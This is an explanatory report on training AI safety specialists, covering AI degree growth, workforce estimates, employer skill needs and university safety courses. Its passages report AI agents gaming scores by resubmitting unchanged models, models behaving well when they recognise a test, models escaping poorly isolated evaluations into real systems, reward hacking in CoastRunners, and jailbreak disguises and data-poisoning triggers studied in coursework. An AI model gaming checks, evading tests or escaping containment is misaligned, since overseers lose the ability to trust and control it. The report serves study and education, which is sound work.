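# Teaching AI Safety and Training Safety Specialists Alongside AI Degrees

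## What AI safety work is and how people are trained for it

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. The field is young, and most people in it learned it through an elective course, a student group or a few months of mentored research rather than in the required part of a degree. Universities are opening AI degrees so quickly that researchers struggle to list them all, and most of the American ones don't require a course on AI ethics, let alone safety. Chemical engineering, nuclear power, aerospace and cybersecurity all had to produce safety specialists before AI did, and they did so in quite different ways.

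In one example of a safety failure, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software had alternately classified her as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, and that its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee who was supposed to take over was looking at her phone.

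Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It outscored human players by about 20 percent without finishing the race.

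AI ethics is the study of values, fairness, rights and social effects in the design and use of AI. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is a standard case. Engineers trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and Reuters reported in 2018 that it had marked down résumés containing the word "women's". One could fairly call that an alignment failure too, since Amazon presumably wanted good hires. AI ethics and AI safety overlap, but a student can pass a good ethics course without learning to test a model for dangerous behaviour, so it is risky to assume that an ethics requirement covers safety.

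AI safety work takes several forms, and many people do more than one. Researchers look for methods that make systems behave as intended, or try to work out what happens inside them (called interpretability). Evaluators run planned tests of what a system can do and how it behaves, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make it fail). Safety engineers build filters, monitors and access limits for models in use. Security specialists protect models and the computers they run on from theft and tampering. Governance staff write, negotiate and enforce the rules, whether in a company, a standards body or a government.

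### The boom in AI degrees

Carnegie Mellon University opened the first American bachelor's degree in AI in 2018. By 2021 five schools offered an AI major, according to *Can a major in AI help students in a shaky job market?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The most careful count since then is *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, for which Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University searched the websites of 569 institutions that together produce 86 percent of the country's computer science graduates. Their tool had found 62 AI majors by the end of January 2026. In April they found 73, along with 89 minors and 118 concentrations (specialised tracks inside another degree). About 44 percent of the institutions had some kind of AI programme.

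Other totals come from the same Northeastern centre and differ slightly, probably because its map keeps changing. *AI Degrees on the Rise*, a newsletter article, gives 78 majors and 103 minors for April. Its figure of "at least 1,000 AI programs" is almost certainly a misreading, because the map held 975 entries when Muzny and colleagues described it, and 614 of those were computer science programmes with no AI specialism.

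The April numbers are already too low. In July The Star expected at least another dozen schools to open majors during the year, which would put the total in the high eighties or above. The Los Angeles Times' *USC and UCLA bet big on AI* (2026) lists the University of Southern California, UC Santa Barbara and Northwestern among the newcomers this autumn. Stanford and Berkeley still have no undergraduate AI degree; at Stanford, AI is one of ten tracks within computer science.

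Student numbers are patchier. The Star's *Move over, computer science. Students are flocking to new AI majors* (2025), also a New York Times reprint, reported more than 3,000 students in a new college of AI and cybersecurity at the University of South Florida in autumn 2025, and 150 first-years in the new major at UC San Diego. MIT's AI major had become the second most popular on campus. WKMS's *Two public Kentucky universities launch artificial intelligence degrees this fall* (2026) reported only about 30 students enrolled at the University of Kentucky, where the programme's director hopes for 200, and "a couple" at Murray State.

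Nobody can add these up into a national figure. American universities have had an official classification code for degrees in AI and robotics since 2016, but the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), notes that very few schools use it and most file their AI students under general computer science. Stanford HAI therefore uses a much broader group of "AI software-related" degrees, which includes computer programming and applied mathematics. Master's graduates in that group rose 82 percent between 2022 and 2024. New AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent over the same two years. Less data is available for the rest of the world, though an earlier Stanford HAI count found that the number of English-language AI-related degree programmes had tripled since 2017.

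Some of this growth comes from students who would otherwise have studied computer science. Enrolment in computer science majors at four-year universities fell 11 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows a further 12.4 percent drop in computer and information science at four-year institutions this autumn. The department chair at Murray State told WKMS that he expected to draw students away from his own computer science programme. This shift hardly matters for safety teaching, because the students still have to take AI courses, and the content of those courses matters much more.

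### What an AI degree requires

Muzny and colleagues could read the full requirements of 66 of the majors. They scaled every degree to 120 credits, the usual length of an American bachelor's degree.

| Credits out of 120 | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole major | 65.5 | 36 | 106.7 |
| Required AI courses | 18.1 | 3 | 42 |
| AI electives | 9.9 | 0 | 27 |
| Required computer science other than AI | 19.3 | 3 | 39 |

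The average AI major includes about six compulsory AI courses and three AI electives, assuming three credits per course. A general AI course is compulsory in 92 percent of the majors and a machine learning course in 77 percent. Deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), natural language processing and AI ethics are each compulsory in only slightly more than a third.

AI degrees vary so much that an employer can learn little from the name. Carnegie Mellon requires seven courses in mathematics and statistics and one in ethics, according to *AI Degrees on the Rise*, while Drake University in Iowa offers a bachelor of arts in AI with two mathematics courses. The University of Maryland offers two degrees. One teaches students to build AI systems, and the other prepares them to evaluate and deploy such systems within organisations, law and policy, according to Kertai in *Universities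 Must Rethink AI Education for the AI Economy*. The second degree seems closer to some safety jobs than most technical majors are.

The sources seem to conflict on ethics requirements. The Los Angeles Times reports that nearly all the campuses it surveyed require ethics courses, whereas Muzny and colleagues at Northeastern found a compulsory AI ethics course in only 38 percent of majors and 24 percent of minors. The newspaper surveyed a handful of mostly Californian campuses and may have counted general ethics courses, which the Northeastern team excluded. The 38 percent figure is therefore the safer estimate for the country as a whole.

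The Northeastern team sorted AI courses into thirteen types, from robotics to "Responsible/Ethical AI", but had no type for safety. A compulsory safety course would have ended up under ethics or "miscellaneous", so even this survey, the best of American AI degrees, doesn't show how many require one.

### How many people work on AI safety

The main public count of people working in AI safety is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. It estimates that about 600 people work in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The total of about 1,100 is up from about 400 in the same author's 2022 estimate. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

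The author listed every safety organisation they could find (67 active technical ones and 49 non-technical) and estimated each one's safety headcount after looking at its team page, LinkedIn presence and published output. The post describes each estimate as "an intuitive guess". To calculate growth rates, the author assumed that every organisation had had its 2025 headcount since it was founded, which puts 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was, so the fitted rates of 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for non-technical staff are probably too low.

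A figure of about 1,250 "safety researchers" for 2025 has also circulated this year. It is the same count plus 100 people at the UK's AI Security Institute and 50 on Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme. This may count some people twice, because a version of the original tables already included some 75 people at the institute. "Researchers" is also an inaccurate label for the total, since 500 of them work in policy, advocacy and similar roles.

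The larger errors are probably undercounts. A count of organisations misses university professors who work on robustness but have never called it "AI safety", and company engineers who spend part of the week on safety. It also seems to include too few Chinese groups. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that its estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and inferred that the technical figure was still too low by 50 to 100 percent. The author found this plausible enough to offer reasons for the revisions. One was the changed assumption about early headcounts, which would account for part of the pattern even if there were no undercount today. The count also includes some people who work at safety organisations but don't do safety work.

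There does not seem to be a recount for 2026. If both halves of the field kept growing at the fitted rates, they would now total roughly 1,400 people, or about 2,100 if the technical half is doubled to allow for the worst case of undercounting. The best available guess is somewhere in that range, but it is extrapolated from one person's reading of team pages, so its second digit is too uncertain to use in planning a national training programme. Even the top of the range is smaller than the student body of the new college in South Florida.

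### From a first course to independent work

The usual path into the field, or talent pipeline, starts with a lecture, a reading group or an online course that takes a few hours a week. People who want to do technical work then need to program well and understand machine learning, which they can learn in an AI or computer science degree. Next, they do a small project, often a replication, in which they repeat a published experiment to see whether the result holds. Replications are common because they teach method without requiring an original idea.

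Many then apply for a research fellowship, a funded placement of some months under a mentor, usually outside any degree. The next step is a junior job or a doctorate. The last is independence, when a person can choose promising questions and scope them well without constant guidance. The field calls this ability research taste. People often skip steps. An experienced security engineer may go straight into a safety job, and a lawyer moving into governance has little use for the replication step.

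Universities can enter this sequence in three ways. The first is a dedicated course on AI safety. One willing lecturer can run it as an elective, and it has a full term to go into depth, but it reaches only the students who choose it. The second is embedded teaching, which puts safety material inside courses on other subjects, such as machine learning. It gets a few hours at most, from a lecturer who may know little about safety, but it reaches everyone who takes those courses. A unit in the general AI course would reach students in 92 percent of the majors that Muzny and colleagues examined.

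The third way, a specialist degree, allows the most time for teaching safety but is the most demanding for a university, which must find several staff who can teach the subject and get the programme approved. Muzny and colleagues say that approval for a new AI degree takes one to two years, and they suspect that this is why concentrations outnumber majors. A safety degree would presumably go through the same process, with fewer qualified teachers available.

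Proposals to bring safety into AI education predate the AI boom. In August 2019, two American bodies, the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019). The roadmap called for guidelines for AI curricula at every level from primary school to professional programmes. It recommended making ethics central to the design and operation of AI systems and teaching students to think through the social implications of their work. It also recommended incentives to attract students and researchers to interdisciplinary areas such as safety engineering. It did not propose requiring all computer science students to study safety engineering, and most AI safety teaching is still optional.

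## The skills that safety work requires

Universities that want to teach AI safety have no official list of skills to work from. There doesn't seem to be an agreed equivalent of NICE, the American cybersecurity framework that sets out the knowledge and skills each role requires. Much of the published evidence on what employers want comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS, which runs research fellowships.

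### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS staff carried out the first round in the winter and spring of 2024. They spoke for between 30 minutes and two hours with each of 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the team looked for the most senior safety person it could get at every hiring organisation it could find.

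yams, Jones and colleagues, who wrote up the interviews (the first author uses a pseudonym), sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who run one test after another and let each result guide the next. Connectors link theories about AI risk to experiments, and sometimes open a whole new line of research. Buck Shlegeris, for example, helped to found the study of AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by explaining the work to others. Few people fit one type exactly, and experienced researchers tend to pick up the strengths of the others.

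| Employer or funder in 2024 | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founder already supplied the ideas |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Too few people to manage staff and projects |
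| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | A preference for a few established directions |

University researchers also wanted Iterators most, though they rated Connectors more highly than the companies did. Elsewhere there was little demand for Connectors. When asked whether their organisation could use another Connector, one person replied that "the ideas would have to be really good".

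Readers raised two good objections when the study came out. One was that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Connectors often start organisations, so a survey of existing ones will understate their value. The other came from a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, who wrote that managers were the team's most important hire and that research engineers mattered more than the study suggested. The lead author replied that research engineers are roughly Iterators and that one good manager lets an organisation employ five to ten more of them. Grouping them this way may be right for hiring, but it is too coarse for planning a course, since "Iterator" covers both the person who chooses an experiment and the person who builds the tools to run it.

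### What employers wanted in late 2025

The 2024 interviews are now mostly of historical interest because AI systems have since taken over much of the coding. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government for the second round. Technical employers still preferred Iterators, but Teichman calls research taste perhaps "the most essential and elusive" skill. Senior staff have little time to supervise, so employers look for people who can choose and scope their own work.

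They also wanted people who could work in a production codebase, the large shared body of code behind a working product. Students mostly write small programs that nobody else has to maintain. A new engineer at an AI company has to navigate code that many others wrote, change one part without breaking the rest, and judge whether a piece of code needs to last a week or several years.

This matters most for the staff who build safety methods into products. A change that reduces harmful answers is no use if it also makes the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to Teichman, nobody can study this work outside the big AI companies, which mostly fill the jobs with their own engineers. A degree can therefore only partly prepare students for it. Interviewees suggested giving fellows access to a large shared codebase where they could submit changes for review, and a university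 could presumably do the same.

Communication came up for both technical and governance roles. Employers outside safety want it too. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites an analysis of 530 software job advertisements in New Zealand in which communication skills were the most requested in every type of position. Ordinary teaching in writing and presenting may cover most of what safety specialists need.

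The main gap for governance roles was direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make rules. Interviewees thought people learn much of this only through experience, and recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

These findings call for some caution. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. He did fewer governance interviews than technical ones. The write-up concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. This may well be correct, but MATS has an interest in the conclusion because it runs a training programme and asks for donations at the end of the write-up.

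Job advertisements offer a partial check. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), by a fellow in another programme, counts the skill labels on AI safety and security postings over the three years to March 2026. The postings came from the job board of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Research was the most common label, on 43 percent of postings, followed by policy on 24 percent and software engineering on 21 percent. Many postings had more than one label.

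The order was quite different at AI companies, where information security appeared on 49 percent of the 645 postings, ahead of software engineering (39 percent) and research (37 percent). Security barely features in either MATS study. The board deliberately includes security jobs, which raises the figure, and it misses jobs that employers fill privately. Even so, a university that relied on the MATS interviews alone would probably train too few security specialists. It might also send too many researchers into management, since 52 percent of the 349 leadership postings were labeled management and only 9 percent research.

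### What each role involves

Neither interviews nor job labels explain what people in these roles actually have to do. Published safety work gives a better idea.

An empirical researcher has to turn a vague worry into something measurable and then design an experiment that could prove them wrong. This takes programming, machine learning and enough statistics to tell an improvement from chance variation. A typical task is to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users who are mistaken. The researcher measures how often the model does this, trains it on examples of keeping to the correct answer, and measures again. They then check that the model can still do mathematics and follow instructions, and that the improvement holds on questions unlike those used in training.

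An evaluator has to define a behaviour and build tests that a model cannot pass by accident. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. They disguised harmful requests in three ways: by adding an odd string of text at the end, placing the request inside a role-play, or rewording it. A model that had learned to spot only one disguise would fail on the others. The researchers also kept one further benchmark (a standard test set) hidden until the end.

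Evaluators must also watch for models that behave well because they recognise a test. OpenAI advises developers to track this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Evaluators also need to know how to contain models during tests. In summer 2026, AI companies disclosed that models in misconfigured or poorly isolated evaluations had broken into other organisations' real systems.

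Much of that containment falls to security engineers, who need to understand networks, operating systems and access control, and to think like an attacker. One of their tasks is to prepare an environment where a model can safely run code it has written. They put the code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one), cut the internet connection and remove standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active when nobody needs them. They store the logs where the model cannot alter them, then test the environment by attacking it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company uses teams of its strongest models to try to escape from its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's stricter requirements had taken substantial engineering work and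 significantly delayed research.

Safety engineers need two skills that the MATS interviews hardly mention, hazard analysis and safety cases, both of which come from older industries such as aerospace. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways in which a system could cause harm, made before it does. One widely used method is STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis). The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, and lists the actions each can take. For every action they ask whether harm could follow if:

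- the controller fails to take it;
- the controller takes it in the wrong circumstances;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), by engineers at Iowa State University, describes a worked example in which the system is itself an AI tool for writing hazard analyses. One of the tool's actions is to email a finished report. The second question exposes the hazard that the tool might send a report that still contains errors found by an automatic check. The safety engineer turns this into a constraint that the tool must not send anything until someone has resolved the errors. This hazard can occur without any part breaking, so an engineer who looked only for faulty parts could easily miss it.

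In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published scenario about controlling an advanced model and concluded that it can find causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. He also noted that none of the leading AI companies described a structured approach to hazards in detail.

How serious a hazard is depends on the setting, so the method alone doesn't determine it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. The danger is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not recognise a warning signal. Siddique divides safety engineering into knowledge of the technology, knowledge of the standards, experience of real failures, understanding of the setting and judgement about risk. A lecturer can teach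 the first two fairly easily. The others depend much more on practice, and Siddique doubts that one engineer is usually the strongest in all five.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to let an AI coding assistant work on confidential files. The safety engineer might claim that the assistant cannot send the files outside the company, and support this with tests of a network block and a leak monitor. They would also have to check whether one mistake could disable both safeguards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find limitations in how alignment researchers have used safety cases so far.

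Employers may want these skills more than the interviews suggest. In September 2026, OpenAI still described safety cases as an aspiration and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, it had introduced them. Safety cases require people who can write them and others who can find their flaws.

A governance specialist must understand both the technology and the institution that regulates it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, lists knowledge of government, clear writing for non-experts, a sense of political timing and the ability to work with people who disagree. Some jobs also require deep knowledge of one subject, such as AI hardware or the Chinese AI industry. The review's findings on governance are its least certain, and the fullest public source on that area dated from 2023.

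One such task is to compare a company's safety practices with the law. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. To write a document like this, a specialist has to go through each legal duty, learn from engineers what the company actually does about it, and notice where the company falls short.

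### How automation changes the demand

Teichman's interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years and to make judgement more valuable. He reports that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and leave tangled code that someone has to rewrite.

Forecasts of which types will become more valuable are less consistent. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Around the same time, Kidd expected Amplifiers to be the most wanted in the next year or two, but said that everyone still mainly wanted to hire Iterators.

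The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is a good test of whether AI can do the execution. They set AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

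A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. A method that raised a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them, and they rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

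For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150.

Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct contest. The human researchers never saw a result and had no chance to improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, which a researcher might well have fixed after one trial run. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Anthropic's example is deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers 20 percent, but the researchers' figure is an average over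 six people. Anthropic reports that the agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20 percent.

Even with those allowances, the study suggests that AI can now do much of what junior researchers do, at least where the work can be scored reliably. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people on a different safety problem.

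The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Chen and colleagues compared 30 fresh runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no measurable difference. This counts somewhat against the view that research taste will keep its value, although an idea developed in a day may not reflect a person's taste well. People still had to decide which failures mattered and how to measure them. Those decisions were important because agents that optimised a single benchmark produced gains that did not carry over to others.

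The agents also needed monitoring. They broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Another copy of Claude monitored them, so even this job may not remain a human one.

In one test, AI agents struggled with research that had no ready-made score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents drew conclusions from small or artificial datasets and stuck with unpromising approaches. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.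 They left more than half the budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, neither trial was specifically about safety, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were marking. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results on one paper with an OpenAI model, and they plan to repeat the work with newer models, which may do better. For now, the two studies suggest that judgement is most valuable for deciding what to measure, and in research where nobody yet knows how to measure success.

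Hazard analysis also has no answer key. Siddique cites one study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed, and another in which at most 37 percent of AI-generated hazard scenarios made sense. Those models are now old, but Siddique worries more about a problem that would remain with better ones. An engineer who starts from an AI's draft may spend the time checking it and never look for what it left out. Siddique proposes that engineers do their own analysis first and then ask the AI to find gaps. The argument is theoretical, with no trial on working engineers, but the habit takes little effort to teach.

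Nobody seems to have counted junior safety jobs over time, so the fall in demand remains a forecast. yams and colleagues describe Iterators as acquiring research taste by running many experiments, but agents are taking over that work. If demand does fall, students will need another way to get that practice. They could write down the result they expect before an agent runs an experiment and then explain any difference, or review AI-written code in which the lecturer has hidden mistakes.

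## Dedicated university courses on AI safety

Students do quite different work in different dedicated courses on AI safety. In autumn 2025, students on a Harvard course reproduced published experiments and then ran their own. Students on a 2024 course at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo wrote no code and learned to analyse risks and plan tests. Staff at both universities have published detailed accounts with survey results, so these two courses are easier to judge than most.

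### Harvard: replicate, then extend

Boaz Barak, who divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI's alignment team, taught CS 2881 with four teaching assistants. The head assistant, Roy Rinberg, described the course in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*. The interest form drew 274 responses, and about 70 students got a place. Half were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students.

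In the syllabus for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), Barak asked for proficiency in proofs, probability and information theory, an undergraduate-level grounding in machine learning, and enough Python to train a basic neural network. Applicants had to demonstrate some of this before term by completing a "homework zero" (Barak, 2025, *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*), in which they replicated a version of emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Harvard repaid up to $40 of each applicant's computing costs.

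Staff then chose students based on their homework, interest and background. The homework tests whether someone can train a model and measure the effect, which a transcript may not show. However, applicants had only about two weeks in summer to do it, which probably favoured people already following the field.

The class met once a week for nearly three hours. Students read papers beforehand and commented on them online, where Barak could see what had confused them. He or a guest then lectured, and in most weeks a group of about four students spent 15 minutes presenting a small experiment on the day's topic. For the week on jailbreaks, for example, the syllabus listed an experiment in which some students would build a collection of jailbreaks while others studied how a model's answers changed with the amount of reasoning it did. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Barak wrote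 that failed experiments were worth presenting too, because researchers usually hear only about the finished product. The presentations took a lot of work but were voluntary and earned no credit. Rinberg would give credit for them in future.

Students completed two main projects. For the midterm, they replicated a result from one of five suggested papers and added a variation, such as testing whether the result held with different prompts or on another model. The final project was a five-to-ten-page paper in the style of a machine learning conference, along with a printed poster. Most students worked in groups of two to four. They could extend a replication or pursue a more open research question. For open questions, staff looked for a plausible account of how the work would help, well-designed tests and a proper review of earlier research. About two weeks after receiving the assignment,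 groups had to write a one-page proposal and meet a teaching assistant.

Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) page lists most of the course's roughly 23 final projects. One group reproduced an Anthropic result in which a model detects and names a concept that researchers have inserted into its internal activity. The small open model they used succeeded 20 percent of the time, and changing the prompt easily made it fail. It was better at judging how strongly the concept had been inserted, with up to 70 percent accuracy. Another group trained 175 models on data containing different amounts of poisoned text and found that a hidden trigger worked half the time once about 3.6 percent of the data was poisoned.

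Rinberg concluded that universities are well placed to do this kind of checking, since many safety papers report that a method worked without showing when it fails. That seems right, because a student who finds that a published result is fragile learns about research methods and gives the field useful information.

### Shibaura: risk analysis without programming

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a graduate elective with 35 students, including some exchange students and undergraduates. The course condensed a 14-week semester into seven Wednesday mornings of three and a half hours. Many students had used generative AI a lot but had little vocabulary for what could go wrong with it, so the lecturers left out programming and concentrated on recognising failures, planning tests and arguing for remedies.

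A typical morning had about 100 minutes of lectures or invited talks. Fixed groups of five or six students then discussed a set topic for an hour, gave short presentations and took questions from their classmates. The first two weeks covered machine learning and simple generative models, and the next four moved through alignment, interpretability, evaluation and governance. Students gave their final presentations in week seven.

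Attendance counted for 20 percent of the grade, a midterm presentation for 30 percent, and a final presentation and a report of more than two pages for 50 percent. For the midterm, each group had to pick a concrete failure, such as a chatbot inventing facts, and propose ways to detect it and one or two remedies. In the report, the group set out a research plan that named the risks, the people the system might harm, the tests, the standard for success and the reasons for the proposed remedy. Staff marked the clarity of the risk analysis, the choice of tests, the quality of the evidence and the communication.

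This is closer to safety engineers' hazard analysis than most of Harvard's projects were. It also costs almost nothing to run and suits people heading for governance jobs. But students only had to plan tests, not run them, so they could finish the course without discovering that a sensible-looking test measures the wrong thing. One group went further, and its project became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

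Some students asked for actual coding, and others wanted fewer guest talks. Tan and colleagues plan to invite fewer guests and to add introductory videos with a quiz, as well as live demonstrations of five to eight minutes, such as an attempt to trick a model with hidden instructions.

### What the student surveys can show

Both courses did well on paper. Forty-four of 65 students responded to Harvard's official course evaluation (2025), and the 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Feedback on students' work was the weak point, at 3.59, slightly below the department's average. Only five of 32 respondents found the course difficult, and several wanted more technical material or more time for the final project, which staff had introduced only in early November.

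Eighteen of 32 respondents said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". The question did not ask how their plans had changed, so the result does not show whether the course will bring more people into a field that is short of them. Twenty-one of 69 students answered a second survey. Rinberg had ChatGPT summarise their answers and edited the summary only lightly, so it is useful mainly as a list of complaints and suggestions.

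At Shibaura, 19 of the 35 students answered. On each of three outcomes (machine learning basics, knowledge of applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety), 16 of the 19 said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal, one was neutral, and two said "not at all". The identical counts may mean that students were rating the course overall rather than judging each skill separately.

Self-reported learning from volunteers is weak evidence, partly because people who disliked a course or drifted away from it may be less likely to fill in the form. The 16 satisfied learners at Shibaura are 84 percent of those who answered but only 46 percent of the class. The 18 Harvard students whose plans changed are 28 percent of the 65. The true shares are probably higher than these minimums, but nobody knows by how much.

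Another problem is that the students chose the course, and at Harvard they competed to get in. Chooi, a student who wrote up the first class with Siwek and Wang, was already helping to run Harvard's student AI safety team. Someone like that may well end up working in safety even without the course.

Finally, neither university tested students' safety skills before and after its course, and students' feeling that they have learned does not show that they can do the work. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot show that the course caused any gains, and that no one marked the reports blind. They plan to add both kinds of check.

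Harvard had an unusually good chance to gather better evidence because far more students were interested than it had places for. Staff could have admitted applicants with similar homework scores by lottery and, a year later, compared those admitted with those turned away. The published projects are the best evidence from either course, because outsiders can read them and try to repeat them. They show what groups could produce with help, but little about what each member learned.

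### How other courses compare

Other universities use designs between these two. Stanford's CS120 (2025) lets students submit an experiment, a literature review or policy recommendations as their final project. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) lasts five days, with lectures for all students and labs only for those in one doctoral centre. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) has a weekly lecture and a weekly exercise class.

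Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) has the most distinctive method. Each week, two panels of students debate research papers. One student presents the paper, two attack it and two defend it, and then the class joins in. Critics must name the missing experiment rather than just call the evidence weak. The audience scores the paper before and after the debate, so everyone can see whether it changed any minds.

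The details for Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon in the table come from a review of courses by Tan and colleagues.

| Course | Level | Prerequisites | Practical work | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120, autumn 2025 | Undergraduate | Unclear; optional machine learning recap in week 1 | Optional experiment as final project | Weekly quizzes; project (one third); two peer reviews (one twelfth) |
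| Princeton COS 598A, spring 2025 | Graduate | Unclear | Research project in teams of two or three | Debates 35%; participation 15%; project 50% |
| Berkeley DeCal, 2024 | Undergraduate, student-led | Unclear; pitched as an introduction | Two or three small coding projects | Readings, reflections and projects |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783, 2025 | Graduate | Unclear | Work on robustness, privacy, data poisoning and jailbreaks | Assignments and projects |
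| Oxford, October 2025 | Doctoral; lectures open to all students | Probability, optimisation, deep learning, Python | Four three-hour labs | Lab participation; 1,500-word report |
| Tübingen, summer 2026 | Master's | Earlier deep learning or similar course helpful | Weekly exercises | Unclear |

Berkeley's course is unusual because students teach it. The university's DeCal programme lets undergraduates run classes for credit with a member of staff as sponsor. This gets round the shortage of lecturers who know the subject. The course's small projects also demand more of students than a non-credit reading group such as MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). However, the teachers may be only a little ahead of their classmates, and because they graduate, someone has to rebuild the team every year or two.

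Courses also exist outside the United States and Europe, though less public information is available about them. In *Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu lists a course at Peking University in China. BIMSA, a mathematics institute in Beijing, has offered *Safety of Large Language Models* to graduate students and technical professionals who already know machine learning. Its lectures cover how language models work, then hallucination, adversarial attacks and alignment. Tan and colleagues found that most courses in Japan concentrate on ethics and general AI literacy, with little practice in testing systems.

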